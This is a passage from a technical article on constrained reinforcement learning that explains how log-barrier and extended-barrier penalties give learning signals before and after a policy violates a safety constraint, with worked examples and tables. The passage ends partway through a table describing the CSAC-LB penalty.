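# Learning gradients for constrained reinforcement learning after a safety constraint has been violated

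## Unsafe policies, unsafe states and the two parts of the learning signal

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent, such as a simulated robot, repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters, θ, so that the agent collects more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, and a limit on how much of it the policy may accumulate. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm that is learning to assemble a product in a factory and could damage itself or hurt people working nearby if it were free to try anything.

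Most research on constrained reinforcement learning looks for the best policy that satisfies the safety constraint. A narrower problem arises in almost every training run, when the policy already violates the constraint and the learning algorithm has to correct it. Researchers disagree about how the algorithm should do this. Penalties that are nearly identical while the constraint is satisfied can behave very differently once it is violated, and some provide no gradient that would reduce the violation.

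### The constrained problem

The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward and a cost for every step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The expected discounted reward of a policy π is then

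J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where E is the average over many runs of the policy. The expected cumulative cost, J_C(π), is the same sum with costs in place of rewards. Given a cost limit d, a policy is feasible if J_C(π) ≤ d, and the task is to find the feasible policy with the highest J. Some applications limit the average cost per step instead. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, mention a cellular network whose operator wants the highest throughput while keeping average latency acceptable.

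The excess cost of a policy π with parameters θ is g(θ) = J_C(π) − d, its cost minus the limit. The policy is infeasible when g is positive and below the limit when g is negative. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) state the constraint in the same form, g(θ) ≤ 0, in *CSPO*, one of the newest methods in this area.

In the Gather benchmark, an agent earns reward for collecting apples and incurs cost for collecting bombs. Liu and colleagues used two apples, eight bombs and a cost limit of 0.1, which allows roughly one bomb in every ten runs.

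### Two senses of "unsafe"

Because the limit applies to an average, "unsafe" can mean two things. A policy is unsafe, or infeasible, when its expected cost exceeds d. A state is unsafe when being in it incurs cost, or when the expected cost from that state onward exceeds the limit. Achiam and colleagues divide the states of their tasks into safe and unsafe ones and assign a cost of 1 for being in an unsafe one. A feasible Gather policy still hits a bomb occasionally, while an infeasible policy may spend nearly all its time in harmless states and exceed the limit because of a few high-cost ones.

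A state can also be unsafe well before the agent violates a constraint. In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe a car following another car too fast. The two will not collide in the next instant, but braking force is limited, so at some point a collision becomes inevitable. Their theory distinguishes between states where no policy can satisfy the constraint and states where the current policy fails but a better one might succeed. *Recovery RL* (2020) instead uses a network to estimate, for each state and action, the probability that the agent will later violate the constraint.

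The two senses need different remedies. A single weight on total cost is enough to lower an average, but *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such methods "fundamentally ill-equipped" to enforce a requirement in every state. Below, "infeasible" refers to policies and "unsafe" to states.

### How a policy learns from reward and cost

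A gradient is a vector that points in the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. Policy-gradient methods estimate the gradient of J from sampled runs:

∇J = E[ ∇ log π(a|s) · A(s,a) ]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The advantage A(s,a) is the expected future reward after taking a in s, minus the expected future reward from s under the policy. A step along this gradient makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

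The agent has to estimate these expectations, which it does with a network called a critic. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), constrained methods usually train two critics, one for reward and one for cost. The cost advantage, A_C, has the same definition with cost in place of reward, but a positive value marks an action that incurs a higher cost than usual, so training should make that action rarer.

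### Why training crosses the limit

Policies usually violate the constraint early in training, because a network with random parameters acts roughly at random, which often incurs a high cost. In Gather, Liu and colleagues report a cost of around 0.8 for the randomly initialised policy, eight times the limit of 0.1. In Yang and colleagues' emergency-braking task, a policy trained for 50 steps ends up violating the constraint, while one trained for 10,000 steps satisfies it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function*. They argue that an agent without prior knowledge has to visit unsafe states, because neural networks extrapolate poorly and cannot predict where the boundary lies without examples from the unsafe side.

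Even a competent agent can violate the constraint, because doing so often earns more reward. When Achiam and colleagues trained an algorithm that ignored cost on their tasks, the highest-reward behaviour it found broke the constraints. In such tasks, the best policy that satisfies the constraint tends to be right at the limit, so a small error can cause a violation. Learning a new skill can also cause one. In one of their tasks, a four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a narrower safe region. Under one of the baseline methods, it roughly satisfied the constraint until around iteration 350, when it learned to run and the cost rose sharply.

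The learner also has to estimate g from a finite number of runs or from a critic, and either can be wrong. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) names inaccurate cost estimates as one reason why updates produce infeasible policies. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022), where the agent saw only part of the environment, bias in the cost critic prevented it from learning safe policies. The remedy was to set the weight on cost from the real cost of each training episode. *SafeDreamer* (2023) reports that critic errors hurt one common family of methods when the limit is low. This makes sense because an error of 0.1 hardly matters against a limit of 25 but is as large as a limit of 0.1.

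Even with perfect estimates an update can overshoot, because it relies on an approximation that holds only near the current policy. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how bad this can get. After one exact update of their method,

J_C ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

where δ caps how far the policy may move in one step and ε is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 the last term comes to about 1,400ε. This is a worst case, and in their simpler tasks the measured cost tracked the limit almost exactly, but as a guarantee it leaves a great deal of room. Other methods overshoot for reasons of their own. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace violations during training to oscillation in the weight that their predecessors placed on cost.

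### The penalty slope and the cost gradient

Many remedies subtract from the reward a penalty φ that depends on the excess cost. The learner then tries to increase J(θ) − φ(g(θ)), and the chain rule of calculus gives the direction of its update:

∇[ J − φ(g) ] = ∇J − φ′(g) · ∇g

The penalty's part of the learning signal is the product of the penalty slope, φ′(g), and the cost gradient, ∇g. The slope is a single number that sets how strongly cost weighs against reward. The cost gradient is a vector with one entry for every parameter of the network, and its negative is the direction that lowers cost fastest. Changing the penalty's shape (to a logarithm, a square or a straight line, for example) changes only the slope. The cost gradient is estimated from the sampled runs and the cost critic, so changing φ cannot correct errors in it.

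Putting the policy-gradient formula into the chain rule gives

E[ ∇ log π(a|s) · ( A − φ′(g) · A_C ) ]

so the slope works like an exchange rate between reward advantage and cost advantage. A change in the slope can still turn the update as a whole, since it alters the mix of the two.

The update depends on the slope of the penalty at the current policy, not on its value. A penalty of a million contributes nothing if it is flat there, while a penalty of 0.01 with a steep slope may dominate. This is easy to forget when looking at a plot of a penalty function, because height is easier to notice than slope.

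Methods that look quite different share this structure. The log barrier of Liu and colleagues multiplies the cost gradient by 1/(−μg), where the constant μ sets how sharp the barrier is. Belouadah and colleagues multiply the cost gradient by a gradually adjusted weight plus a term that grows with the violation.

How steep does the slope have to be? For plain gradient ascent the answer follows from the formula above. A small step changes g in proportion to ∇J · ∇g − φ′(g)‖∇g‖², where ‖∇g‖ is the length of the cost gradient. The excess cost therefore falls only if

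φ′(g) > (∇J · ∇g) / ‖∇g‖²

The right-hand side measures how strongly pursuing reward increases cost. If it is negative, pursuing reward lowers cost, and the policy would recover without any penalty. If it is positive, the slope must exceed it. Halving the length of the cost gradient while keeping its direction doubles the required slope, and if the gradient is zero, no slope is large enough. Belouadah and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from geometry. To first order, the shortest step back to the limit has length g/‖∇g‖, so corrections should be stronger where the cost is flat and gentler where it is steep, to avoid overshooting.

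Experiments suggest that the range of workable penalty weights can be narrow. Achiam and colleagues tested fixed penalties, which have the same slope everywhere, on the circle-running robot. A weight of 1 produced policies that optimized for reward and accumulated massive costs. With a weight of 5, the robot kept its costs down but never learned to earn any reward.

### The price of the limit

Somewhere between too little and too much lies a particular number, the optimal multiplier λ*. At the best feasible policy, if the limit really does hold the reward back, no small change can raise reward without also raising cost. The two gradients must then point the same way:

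∇J = λ* · ∇g

λ* is the reward given up per unit of cost at the solution. Loosen the limit by a small amount u, and the best achievable reward rises by about λ* times u. Economists would recognise this as a shadow price, the term that *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) uses for it. *CLAUSE* (2025) states the result for constrained Markov decision processes: under standard regularity conditions, the derivative of the optimal reward with respect to the cost budget equals λ*. Larger changes obey an inequality. By a lemma in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), tightening a constraint loses at most the size of the change times the λ* of the tighter problem.

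When the limit does not bind, λ* is zero. Liu and colleagues came close to this case when they loosened the Gather limit from 0.1 to 1. Their method and that of Achiam and colleagues then earned almost the same reward as the corresponding unconstrained algorithms.

λ* is also the value that the slope condition takes at the solution, as one can check by substituting λ* · ∇g for ∇J. Away from the solution the required slope may be higher or lower. A penalty with a slope just above λ* may therefore fail to bring back a policy that has strayed a long way.

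A one-parameter problem illustrates all of this. Let the reward be 3θ and the excess cost be g = θ, so the constraint is θ ≤ 0. The best feasible point is θ = 0. Allowing an excess cost of u would raise the best achievable reward to 3u, so λ* = 3. Suppose θ starts at 1, one unit over the limit.

A learner with no penalty follows the reward gradient, which is 3 everywhere. With a step size of 0.1, it adds 0.3 to θ at each update. After ten updates it reaches θ = 4, where the reward is 12 and the violation is four times as large as at the start. θ keeps increasing for as long as training lasts.

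With a penalty, the update becomes θ + 0.1 × (3 − φ′(θ)). The cost gradient is 1 at every point, so the slope alone decides which way the learner moves:

| Penalty slope at θ = 1 | θ after one update | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | moves out as fast as with no penalty |
| 2 | 1.1 | moves out more slowly |
| 3 | 1.0 | stays where it is |
| 5 | 0.8 | moves back towards the limit |

The example is an easy case because it has no noise, the cost gradient is always exact, and the slope needed for recovery is 3 at every point. Even so, a penalty with a constant slope of 5 would not settle at the limit. It would push θ past zero into negative values, losing reward after the violation had been corrected. A useful penalty needs a slope above 3 outside the limit and below 3 well inside it. The log barrier has the right slopes inside the limit, but it is undefined at θ = 1, where it would require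 the logarithm of −1.

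## The case for never leaving the safe region

Defenders of the log barrier do not see its behaviour at θ = 1 as a defect, because they think the learner should never be there. If the first policy satisfies the constraint and no update crosses the limit, the excess cost g stays negative throughout training, so a learning signal for positive g is unnecessary. This is called the interior-point view, after a family of optimization methods that approach the solution from inside the feasible set.

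Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of tuning a machine that must stay below a temperature limit. The machine can break during tuning as easily as afterwards, so the settings tried along the way must be safe too. Zeng and Zhang (2018), in *A Logarithmic Barrier Method For Proximal Policy Optimization*, also argue against penalties that act only on violations, because the solution of the penalised problem often lies outside the limit and approaches it only as the penalty weight grows very large.

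Zeng and Zhang used their barrier to limit how much each update changes the policy. Every update begins at the current policy, where the change is zero, so the starting point is always inside the limit. A limit on cost doesn't guarantee this, because the current policy may already exceed it.

### The slope of the log barrier

The log barrier is the penalty φ(g) = −log(−g)/μ. For a feasible policy −g is positive. It is the slack, the amount of cost the policy could still add before reaching the limit. As the slack shrinks to zero the penalty rises to infinity. The derivative of log(−g) with respect to g is 1/g, so the penalty slope is

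φ′(g) = −1/(μg)

which is positive when g is negative. With μ = 20, the slope is 0.05 at g = −1, 0.5 at −0.1, 5 at −0.01 and 50 at −0.001. Unless the cost gradient vanishes near the limit, there is always some point short of it where cost outweighs reward.

In the running example, with reward 3θ and g = θ, the reward and the barrier balance where the barrier's slope equals 3, at θ = −1/(3μ), or about −0.017 for μ = 20. The learner settles there with a reward of −0.05, slightly less than the 0 it could get at the limit. Slack times slope always equals 1/μ, so the barrier keeps a policy roughly 1/(μλ*) from the limit, where λ* is the optimal multiplier.

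Belouadah and colleagues note that a larger μ makes gradients near the boundary steeper, but at any fixed distance from the limit, a larger μ makes the slope smaller. The slope instead changes more abruptly around the point where the policy settles. In the example, its rate of change there is 9μ, which is 180 for μ = 20 and 450 for μ = 50. A sharper barrier sacrifices less reward but leaves less room for error.

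### Interior-point Policy Optimization

Liu and colleagues built Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO) on this barrier. They start from an ideal penalty that is zero while the constraint holds and infinite once the policy violates it. Such a penalty has no usable slope, so they approximate it with the log barrier. For the reward they use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that removes the incentive to change the probability of an action too much in one update. Each iteration has three steps:

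1. Run the current policy several times and record its observations, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Compute the advantages and estimate the excess cost for each constraint.
3. Add log(−g)/μ to the PPO objective for each constraint, and change the policy's parameters by a gradient step on the total.

Extra constraints are easy to add because each needs only one more logarithm. Liu and colleagues also prove that, with m constraints, the barrier lowers the best achievable objective by at most m/μ. In the running example, the loss is exactly 1/μ. Their proof treats the barrier's slope at the solution as a multiplier and assumes that a point where the gradient is zero minimises the resulting weighted sum of reward and cost. That holds for convex problems, but problems with neural-network policies are not generally convex, so for them the bound is better read as a guide to choosing μ. In experiments,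 a larger μ raised both reward and cost and slowed convergence, so Liu and colleagues suggest finding μ by binary search.

The barrier has some slope everywhere inside the limit, so IPO keeps lowering cost after the policy becomes feasible. With the limit on the Gather task loosened to 1 bomb per run, IPO ended at around 0.25.

The random initial policy was feasible under that looser limit. Under the limit of 0.1 in the main Gather experiment, it would start with g = 0.7, where the barrier is undefined. Liu and colleagues remark that when a policy violates a constraint, the learner must first adjust it to satisfy the constraint, since the penalty is infinite, but they give no procedure for this. Their pseudocode initialises the policy and then takes steps on the barrier objective, with no branch for positive g. They still report successful training on this task, so their program presumably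 handled the infeasible start in some way that the pseudocode omits.

A learner that starts in the safe region can still leave it, because the barrier is infinitely high only at the limit and a step of finite length can jump over it. In the running example with μ = 20 and a step size of 0.1, the barrier's slope at θ = −0.1 is 0.5, too small to counter a reward gradient of 3, so the next update lands at θ = 0.15, outside the limit. At θ = −0.001 the slope is 50, and the update moves the learner back to θ = −4.7. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which applies the log barrier to learning from people's preferences, states that the steps must also be small enough never to overrun the barrier's repulsion.

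### A step size tied to the slack

LB-SGD (log-barrier stochastic gradient descent), an algorithm by Usmanova and colleagues, applies that condition at each update. It estimates the slack and limits the step length accordingly.

Write α for the slack and a for the size of the rate at which cost changes along the direction of the step. The constraint also has to be smooth, meaning that its gradient cannot change faster than some known rate M. After a move of length s, the new excess cost then satisfies

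g_new ≤ g + a·s + M·s²/2

LB-SGD allows a move no longer than

s = α / (2a + √(αM))

Substituting this value into the inequality shows that the last two terms add up to at most α/2. At least half the slack therefore remains after every update, however steeply the reward increases towards the limit. In the running example, a = 1 and M = 0, so the learner can move by at most half its slack. From θ = −0.1 it goes to −0.05, whereas a fixed step size of 0.1 took it to 0.15.

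Repeatedly halving the slack would never cross the limit, but it would eventually stall training because the steps shrink along with the slack. The barrier prevents this. *Safe non-smooth black-box optimization with application to policy search* (Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour, 2019) sketches the proof for an earlier version of the method, in two cases. Far from the limit, one step cannot use up too much of the slack. Close to it, the factor 1/(μα) is so large that the cost term dominates the update and pushes the policy away from the limit. The slack therefore stays above a fixed multiple of 1/μ. LB-SGD adds a second cap on the step size to keep the barrier's gradient from changing too much within one update.

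The second case fails if the cost gradient vanishes near the limit, so the proof must assume it does not. With several constraints, there must also be a direction that leads away from all the nearby limits at once. Usmanova and colleagues also assume that the learner knows bounds on how fast the cost and its gradient can change, and a starting point with some slack. They acknowledge that without such a starting point, even the first policy might be unsafe.

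Because the learner's measurements are noisy, LB-SGD uses cautious estimates, taking the slack from the low end of its plausible range and *a* from the high end. The guarantee then holds with high probability throughout training. If the estimated slack reaches zero, so does the permitted step, and the algorithm stops.

Usmanova and colleagues tested LB-SGD in reinforcement learning on three simulated robots from Safety Gym, a set of navigation tasks with obstacles. The policy had about 588,400 parameters and acted on camera images. To obtain a safe start, they first trained the agent on an easier version of the task with a larger goal area, then switched to a smaller goal. LB-SGD kept the cost within the limit after the switch on all three robots. A comparison method with an adaptive multiplier had to relearn its weight on cost, and its violations rose quickly, though it ended with slightly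 higher reward.

This is decent evidence that a barrier can keep a safe policy safe while the task changes. It is weaker evidence for the theory, because the agent learned partly from its own model of the environment, and that model's errors violate the theory's assumptions about measurement noise. Training on an easier task first also doesn't remove the need for a safe initial policy, because the agent needs one to start learning the easier task.

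### The price in samples

*A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2025) shows that, in reinforcement learning, LB-SGD needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples to come within ε of the best reward, ignoring logarithmic factors. With high probability, every policy during training satisfies the constraints. An earlier algorithm, C-NPG-PDA, needs about 1/ε⁴ samples, but it guarantees only that violations average out to zero over training, so individual policies may exceed the limit.

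Ni and Kamgarpour call the 1/ε² factor between the two methods the price of safe exploration. To make the result ten times more accurate, LB-SGD needs a million times as many samples, and C-NPG-PDA needs ten thousand times as many.

Much of the sampling is needed near the limit, because the barrier's gradient contains the cost gradient divided by the slack. When the slack is tiny, a small measurement error greatly changes the quotient. According to Ni and Kamgarpour, the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows as one over the fourth power of the slack, so halving the slack takes sixteen times as many runs. This is a problem because the best policy usually lies at the limit.

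These figures compare proven guarantees, and the true gap may be smaller. Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether the extra samples are unavoidable or come from their algorithm and analysis. They also assume that the policy stays random enough to keep exploring, but some common policy classes stop exploring as they become nearly deterministic. In a small gridworld experiment, IPO also stayed safe, but only after its step size was tuned by hand, which LB-SGD did not need.

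### The barrier outside the limit

All of this depends on g being negative. When the policy is infeasible, g is positive and the penalty is undefined, because it would require the logarithm of a negative number. The slope formula −1/(μg) still gives a value when g is positive, but that value is negative.

When the slope φ′(g) is negative, the penalty term in the update, −φ′(g)·∇g, points in the direction that raises cost. The learner adds a multiple of each action's cost advantage instead of subtracting it, so it favours actions because they are costly. For the random Gather policy, with g = 0.7 and μ = 20, the slope would be about −0.07, and every bomb would count as a small reward.

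The running example shows the same thing at θ = 1. With μ = 20, the formula gives a slope of −0.05, and the learner moves to 1 + 0.1 × (3 + 0.05) = 1.305, slightly further out than with no penalty at all. The error is worse close to the limit:

| Starting θ | Slope from the formula | Next θ with the formula | Next θ with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −5 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 0.15 | −0.33 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
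| 1 | −0.05 | 1.305 | 1.30 |

The push in the wrong direction is strongest just beyond the limit, where the learner would need the smallest correction to return to safety. Far outside the limit, the push fades and the learner follows only the reward. Software libraries handle positive g differently, so the behavior in practice varies.

Even a feasible policy can make the barrier undefined, because g is estimated from a limited number of runs. Suppose a Gather policy hits a bomb in 8% of its runs and never more than one per run, so it averages 0.08 bombs per run, below the limit of 0.1. In a batch of 100 runs, it will still hit ten or more bombs about 28% of the time by chance. The estimated g is then zero or positive, and the barrier is undefined.

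In their experiments, Usmanova and colleagues guard against this by replacing any measured slack below a small positive number with that number. With a floor of 0.01 and μ = 20, the slope never exceeds 5, and it stays at 5, with the right sign, for every positive g. A step size of 0.1 would then move the learner from θ = 1 back to 0.8. The team added the floor for numerical stability, and their safety proof does not cover a policy that is actually outside the limit. LB-SGD's own step rule would also make the return very slow, since it limits each move to at most 0.005 when the slack is 0.01. Still, the floor has the same effect as extending the barrier in a straight line, which other researchers have since done on purpose.

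### Finding a feasible policy first

The classical way to handle an infeasible start is to solve a different problem first. Boyd and Vandenberghe state in *Convex Optimization* that the barrier method needs a strictly feasible starting point, one with some slack in every constraint, and they use a "phase I" to find one. In the basic version, which d'Aspremont gives in *Convex Optimization M2*, phase I minimizes a new variable s while requiring every constraint function to be at most s.

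For a single constraint, the requirement is g(θ) ≤ s. At θ = 1, s = 2 satisfies this with strict inequality, so the new problem has a strictly feasible start even though the original does not. The barrier method can then lower s. Once s is negative, the policy is inside the limit, and the second phase can start optimising reward.

The smallest value s can take is g, so with one constraint the first phase lowers cost and ignores reward. In the running example, plain descent on g with a step size of 0.1 reduces θ by 0.1 per update. The learner reaches the limit after ten updates and is strictly inside it, at −0.1, after eleven. By then its reward has dropped from 3 to −0.3, which is below the best feasible reward of 0.

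In reinforcement learning, the first phase takes more than computing time, because someone has to run each intermediate policy to measure how far it is from satisfying the constraint. Until the phase is nearly over, all of these policies violate it. Those violations may be acceptable in a simulator, but on the machine with the temperature limit, they are what the interior-point approach was supposed to prevent. The runs also do nothing to improve reward, and the phase may produce a policy that is safe because it does very little, such as one that keeps a robot standing still.

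The phase may also fail. In a convex problem, if the smallest s is above zero, no feasible point exists. With a neural network, descent may stop at a poor local minimum where g is still positive, even when a feasible policy exists. Some tasks have no strictly feasible policy, although the textbook chapter *Interior-point methods* assumes that one exists. For instance, if costs are never negative and the limit is zero, even a safe policy has g = 0, so the log barrier is undefined for every policy.

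## The case for extending the barrier past the limit

The separate first phase is unnecessary if the barrier has a usable slope outside the limit as well as inside. An extended barrier uses the logarithm for policies with enough slack and a simpler function for policies close to the limit or beyond it. Training can then start from any policy and use the same objective throughout.

Control engineers had used such barriers for years before *Constrained Deep Networks* (Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues, 2019) introduced the version that safe reinforcement learning adopted. Kervadec and colleagues trained networks to outline organs in medical scans and wanted the outlines to match facts known in advance, such as the organ's rough size. A plain log barrier would have required network parameters that already satisfied every constraint on every image, and finding such parameters is itself a hard constrained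 problem.

### A straight line beyond the limit

Their extension replaces the last stretch of the logarithm with a straight line:

φ(g) = −log(−g)/μ  if g ≤ −1/μ²

φ(g) = μg + (1 + 2 log μ)/μ  otherwise

Both expressions equal 2 log(μ)/μ at g = −1/μ², so the penalty has no jump there. The slope of the logarithm, −1/(μg), equals μ at that point, the same as the slope of the line, so the penalty has no kink. For larger g the slope stays at μ, however large the violation.

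The parameter μ therefore sets both where the line begins and how steep it is. The line begins at a slack of 0.04 when μ = 5, whereas raising μ to 20 moves that point to 0.0025 and makes the line four times as steep.

The penalty grows with the violation, but its slope with respect to cost stays constant, so a policy that exceeds the limit by a thousand units trades off reward against cost at the same rate as one that barely exceeds it.

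### How steep the line has to be

In the running example, with reward 3θ and g = θ, a learner with μ = 5 starts at θ = 1 on the straight part, where the slope is 5. With a step size of 0.01, each update lowers θ by 0.02. The learner reaches the limit after 50 updates and the logarithmic part two updates later, then settles at θ = −1/15, where the slope is 3. With a step size of 0.1, it also comes back but then jumps between 0 and −0.2 forever, because the slope changes too quickly around the balance point.

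With μ = 2, the slope outside the limit is 2, less than the reward gradient of 3, so the learner never returns from θ = 1. A learner that starts safely at θ = −1 also crosses the limit, because the slope is only 0.5 there and never exceeds 2. The plain log barrier with μ = 2 would have balanced the reward at θ = −1/6, but the extension replaces that part of the curve with a straight line.

A penalty can have a nonzero gradient everywhere and still fail to bring a policy back within the limit. Exceeding the limit by a small amount u adds about λ*u in reward, where λ* is the optimal multiplier, while a penalty with slope μ subtracts μu. The slope of an extended barrier must therefore exceed λ*. In a convex problem, a slope above λ* is also enough to make the penalised optimum feasible, because each further unit of cost adds no more reward than the one before.

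There is no such assurance for neural-network policies. Suppose the reward in the running example rose by 8 per unit between θ = 0.5 and θ = 1, and by 3 everywhere else. The rate at the limit, λ*, would still be 3. A learner with μ = 5 that started at θ = 2 would move inwards to θ = 1 and stay there, because moving further would lose 8 per unit in reward and save only 5 in penalty. To recover from every starting point, μ has to exceed the highest exchange rate on the way back to the limit.

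Nobody knows λ* before training, and it depends on units. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, λ* also becomes ten times as large, and a slope that worked before may fail. Kervadec and colleagues avoid guessing by raising μ during training, so that it eventually exceeds any finite λ*. They start at 5 and multiply by 1.1 after each epoch (one pass through the training images), which would give about 590 after 50 epochs. The constraints start soft so that the network can learn from the images, then harden.

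A very large μ can make the learner overshoot. With μ = 20 and a step size of 0.1, one update moves the learner inwards by 1.7 from any point outside the limit. A learner at θ = 0.01 needs only a tiny correction, but it lands at −1.69.

### What the extension guarantees

Kervadec and colleagues also prove a bound on the reward that the extended barrier gives up. The slope at the solution acts as a multiplier λ on cost. Every feasible policy has g ≤ 0, so its reward is at most its value of J − λg, and in a convex problem the solution of the penalised problem maximises J − λg over all policies. The best feasible reward therefore exceeds the solution's reward by at most −λg, measured at the solution. Three cases cover this quantity:

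- On the logarithmic part, slope times slack is exactly 1/μ.
- On the line just inside the limit, the slope is μ and the slack is less than 1/μ², so the product is less than 1/μ.
- Outside the limit, −λg is negative.

With m constraints the total is at most m/μ, the same bound as for the plain barrier.

The third case shows that the bound has little to do with recovery, since an infeasible solution also satisfies it by earning extra reward from breaking the constraint. Kervadec and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion about lost reward to solutions that are feasible and globally optimal, and they acknowledge that deep networks may provide neither property.

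Their experiments support the extension more strongly than the theorem does. One test on prostate scans used competing constraints, some requiring the network to mark part of the image as prostate and another forbidding it to mark anything outside a box. The extended barrier reached a Dice score of 0.813, where 1 means perfect overlap with the true outline. A quadratic penalty on violations and two methods with adaptive multipliers all scored 0. Kervadec and colleagues attribute the penalty's failure partly to its zero gradient for satisfied constraints, which lets the network violate one constraint while correcting another.

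These networks had one advantage over a reinforcement learner, which has to estimate the cost gradient. The size of a marked region is a direct function of the network's output, so its gradient can be computed exactly.

### A curve that steepens with the violation

The older form of the extension, usually called a relaxed barrier, continues the logarithm with a parabola. *Beyond Pure Sampling* (2026) credits the function to Hauser and Saccon in 2006, and *Relaxed Logarithmic Barrier Function Based Model Predictive Control of Linear Systems* (2015) traces the first ideas for a quadratic extension to earlier work. The relaxed barrier suits model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a model of the machine, because the planner often has to improve a trajectory that starts out breaking a constraint.

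*Hybrid Systems Differential Dynamic Programming for Whole-Body Motion Planning of Legged Robots* (2020) gives a general formula that extends the barrier with a polynomial of any order k, and says that k = 2 often works well. If the parabola joins the unscaled logarithm, −log(−g), at slack δ, the slope from there on is

φ′(g) = (2δ + g)/δ²

At g = −δ this equals 1/δ, the slope of the logarithm. The second derivatives also match, at 1/δ². The second derivative of the linear extension drops from μ³ to zero where the line begins, although Kervadec and colleagues call their function twice-differentiable. Many planning algorithms use second derivatives, though plain gradient descent does not.

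The two extensions differ most far from the limit. If both join the unscaled logarithm at a slack of 0.1, their slopes are:

| Excess cost g | Slope of the line | Slope of the parabola |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 | 10 | 120 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,020 |

Extending the barrier with a parabola can bring a policy back inside the limit when a straight line fails to. In the running example with μ = 2, the learner never returned under the straight extension. If a parabola starting at the same joining point replaces the straight part, the slope outside the limit becomes 4 + 8g. With a step size of 0.1, the learner then moves from θ = 1 to 0.1, then to −0.08, and settles at −0.125, inside the limit.

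The growing slope keeps the violation finite in this example for any reward gradient, but it doesn't guarantee a feasible policy. If the reward were 6θ, the slope of the same parabola would balance the reward gradient at θ = 0.25, outside the limit. *Feedback MPC for Torque-Controlled Legged Robots* (2019) interprets this part of the relaxed barrier as an augmented Lagrangian, a penalty with one term proportional to g and another proportional to g². For the unscaled barrier, the first term has a fixed weight of 2/δ. If that weight is below λ*, the squared term has to supply the rest of the slope, which it can do only while the constraint is violated.

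A steep slope far from the limit can also do damage. At θ = 1, the slope of 120 in the table would send a learner with a step size of 0.1 to θ = −10.7, and it would need nearly 40 updates to get back close to the limit. The line's slope of 10 would take it to 0.3. A smaller δ makes the jump larger. *Beyond Pure Sampling* warns that a very small δ brings back the numerical instability of the plain logarithm, whereas the 2020 motion planner shrinks δ gradually to penalize violations more and more heavily.

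Researchers have used the parabola in reinforcement learning by adding it to the reward at each step. *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (2025) uses this approach with PPO to teach a one-legged robot to flip. *A Learning Framework for Diverse Legged Robot Locomotion Using Barrier-Based Style Rewards* (2024) argues that the steep gradient outside the limit guides the policy back. The method trains separate critics for the barrier and the ordinary reward and normalizes both advantages so that sharp penalties cannot overwhelm the ordinary reward.

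That rescaling protects training but loses part of the parabola's benefit. Worse violations still count for more than mild ones within a batch of experience, but a batch that is worse throughout gets no greater overall weight, because the rescaling cancels the increase.

Bounding the barrier's slope may not be enough to keep the critic accurate. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2021) point out in *Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints* that a controller samples the world at intervals, so a car can move between samples from a region where the barrier is nearly flat to one where it is steep. The sudden change in cost can make the actor's and critic's weights diverge. Their method uses a relaxed barrier, but also builds its gradient into the controller as a repulsive force, so that avoiding the boundary doesn't depend on the critic alone.

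*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) addresses the same concern with a barrier of the opposite shape. Its soft barrier flattens to zero slope as a measured quantity approaches its limit, and beyond the limit the penalty depends on the size of the violation. This avoids huge gradients at the boundary, but it also removes the resistance where a plain barrier would be strongest, so the barrier has to push the policy back hard enough before that point.

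### CSAC-LB

Zhang and colleagues combined the linear extension with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from stored experience and adds a bonus for varied actions. They call the result CSAC-LB, for constrained soft actor-critic with log barrier. A cost critic estimates the total future cost Q_C(s,a) of taking action a in state s. The penalty applies to this estimate separately for each state and action, so the excess is Q_C(s,a) − d.

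A fast response to violations is attractive when learning from stored experience. The extended barrier's slope takes effect as soon as a violation begins. With an adaptive multiplier, the weight on cost has to rise first, and the policy may keep violating the constraint in the meantime.

Zhang and colleagues did not use the linear extension unaltered, because its slope inside the limit can cost a feasible policy some reward. They pass the excess through a ReLU, the function max(0, x), which turns every negative value into zero, and then subtract 1. Writing e for the excess, the 2024 preprint's penalty amounts to:

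- zero when e is zero or less;
- −log(1 − e)/μ when e is between 0 and 1 − 1/μ²;
- a straight line with slope μ when e is larger.

They set μ to 2, which gives these values:

| Excess e | Penalty | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 0 | 0 |
| just above 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
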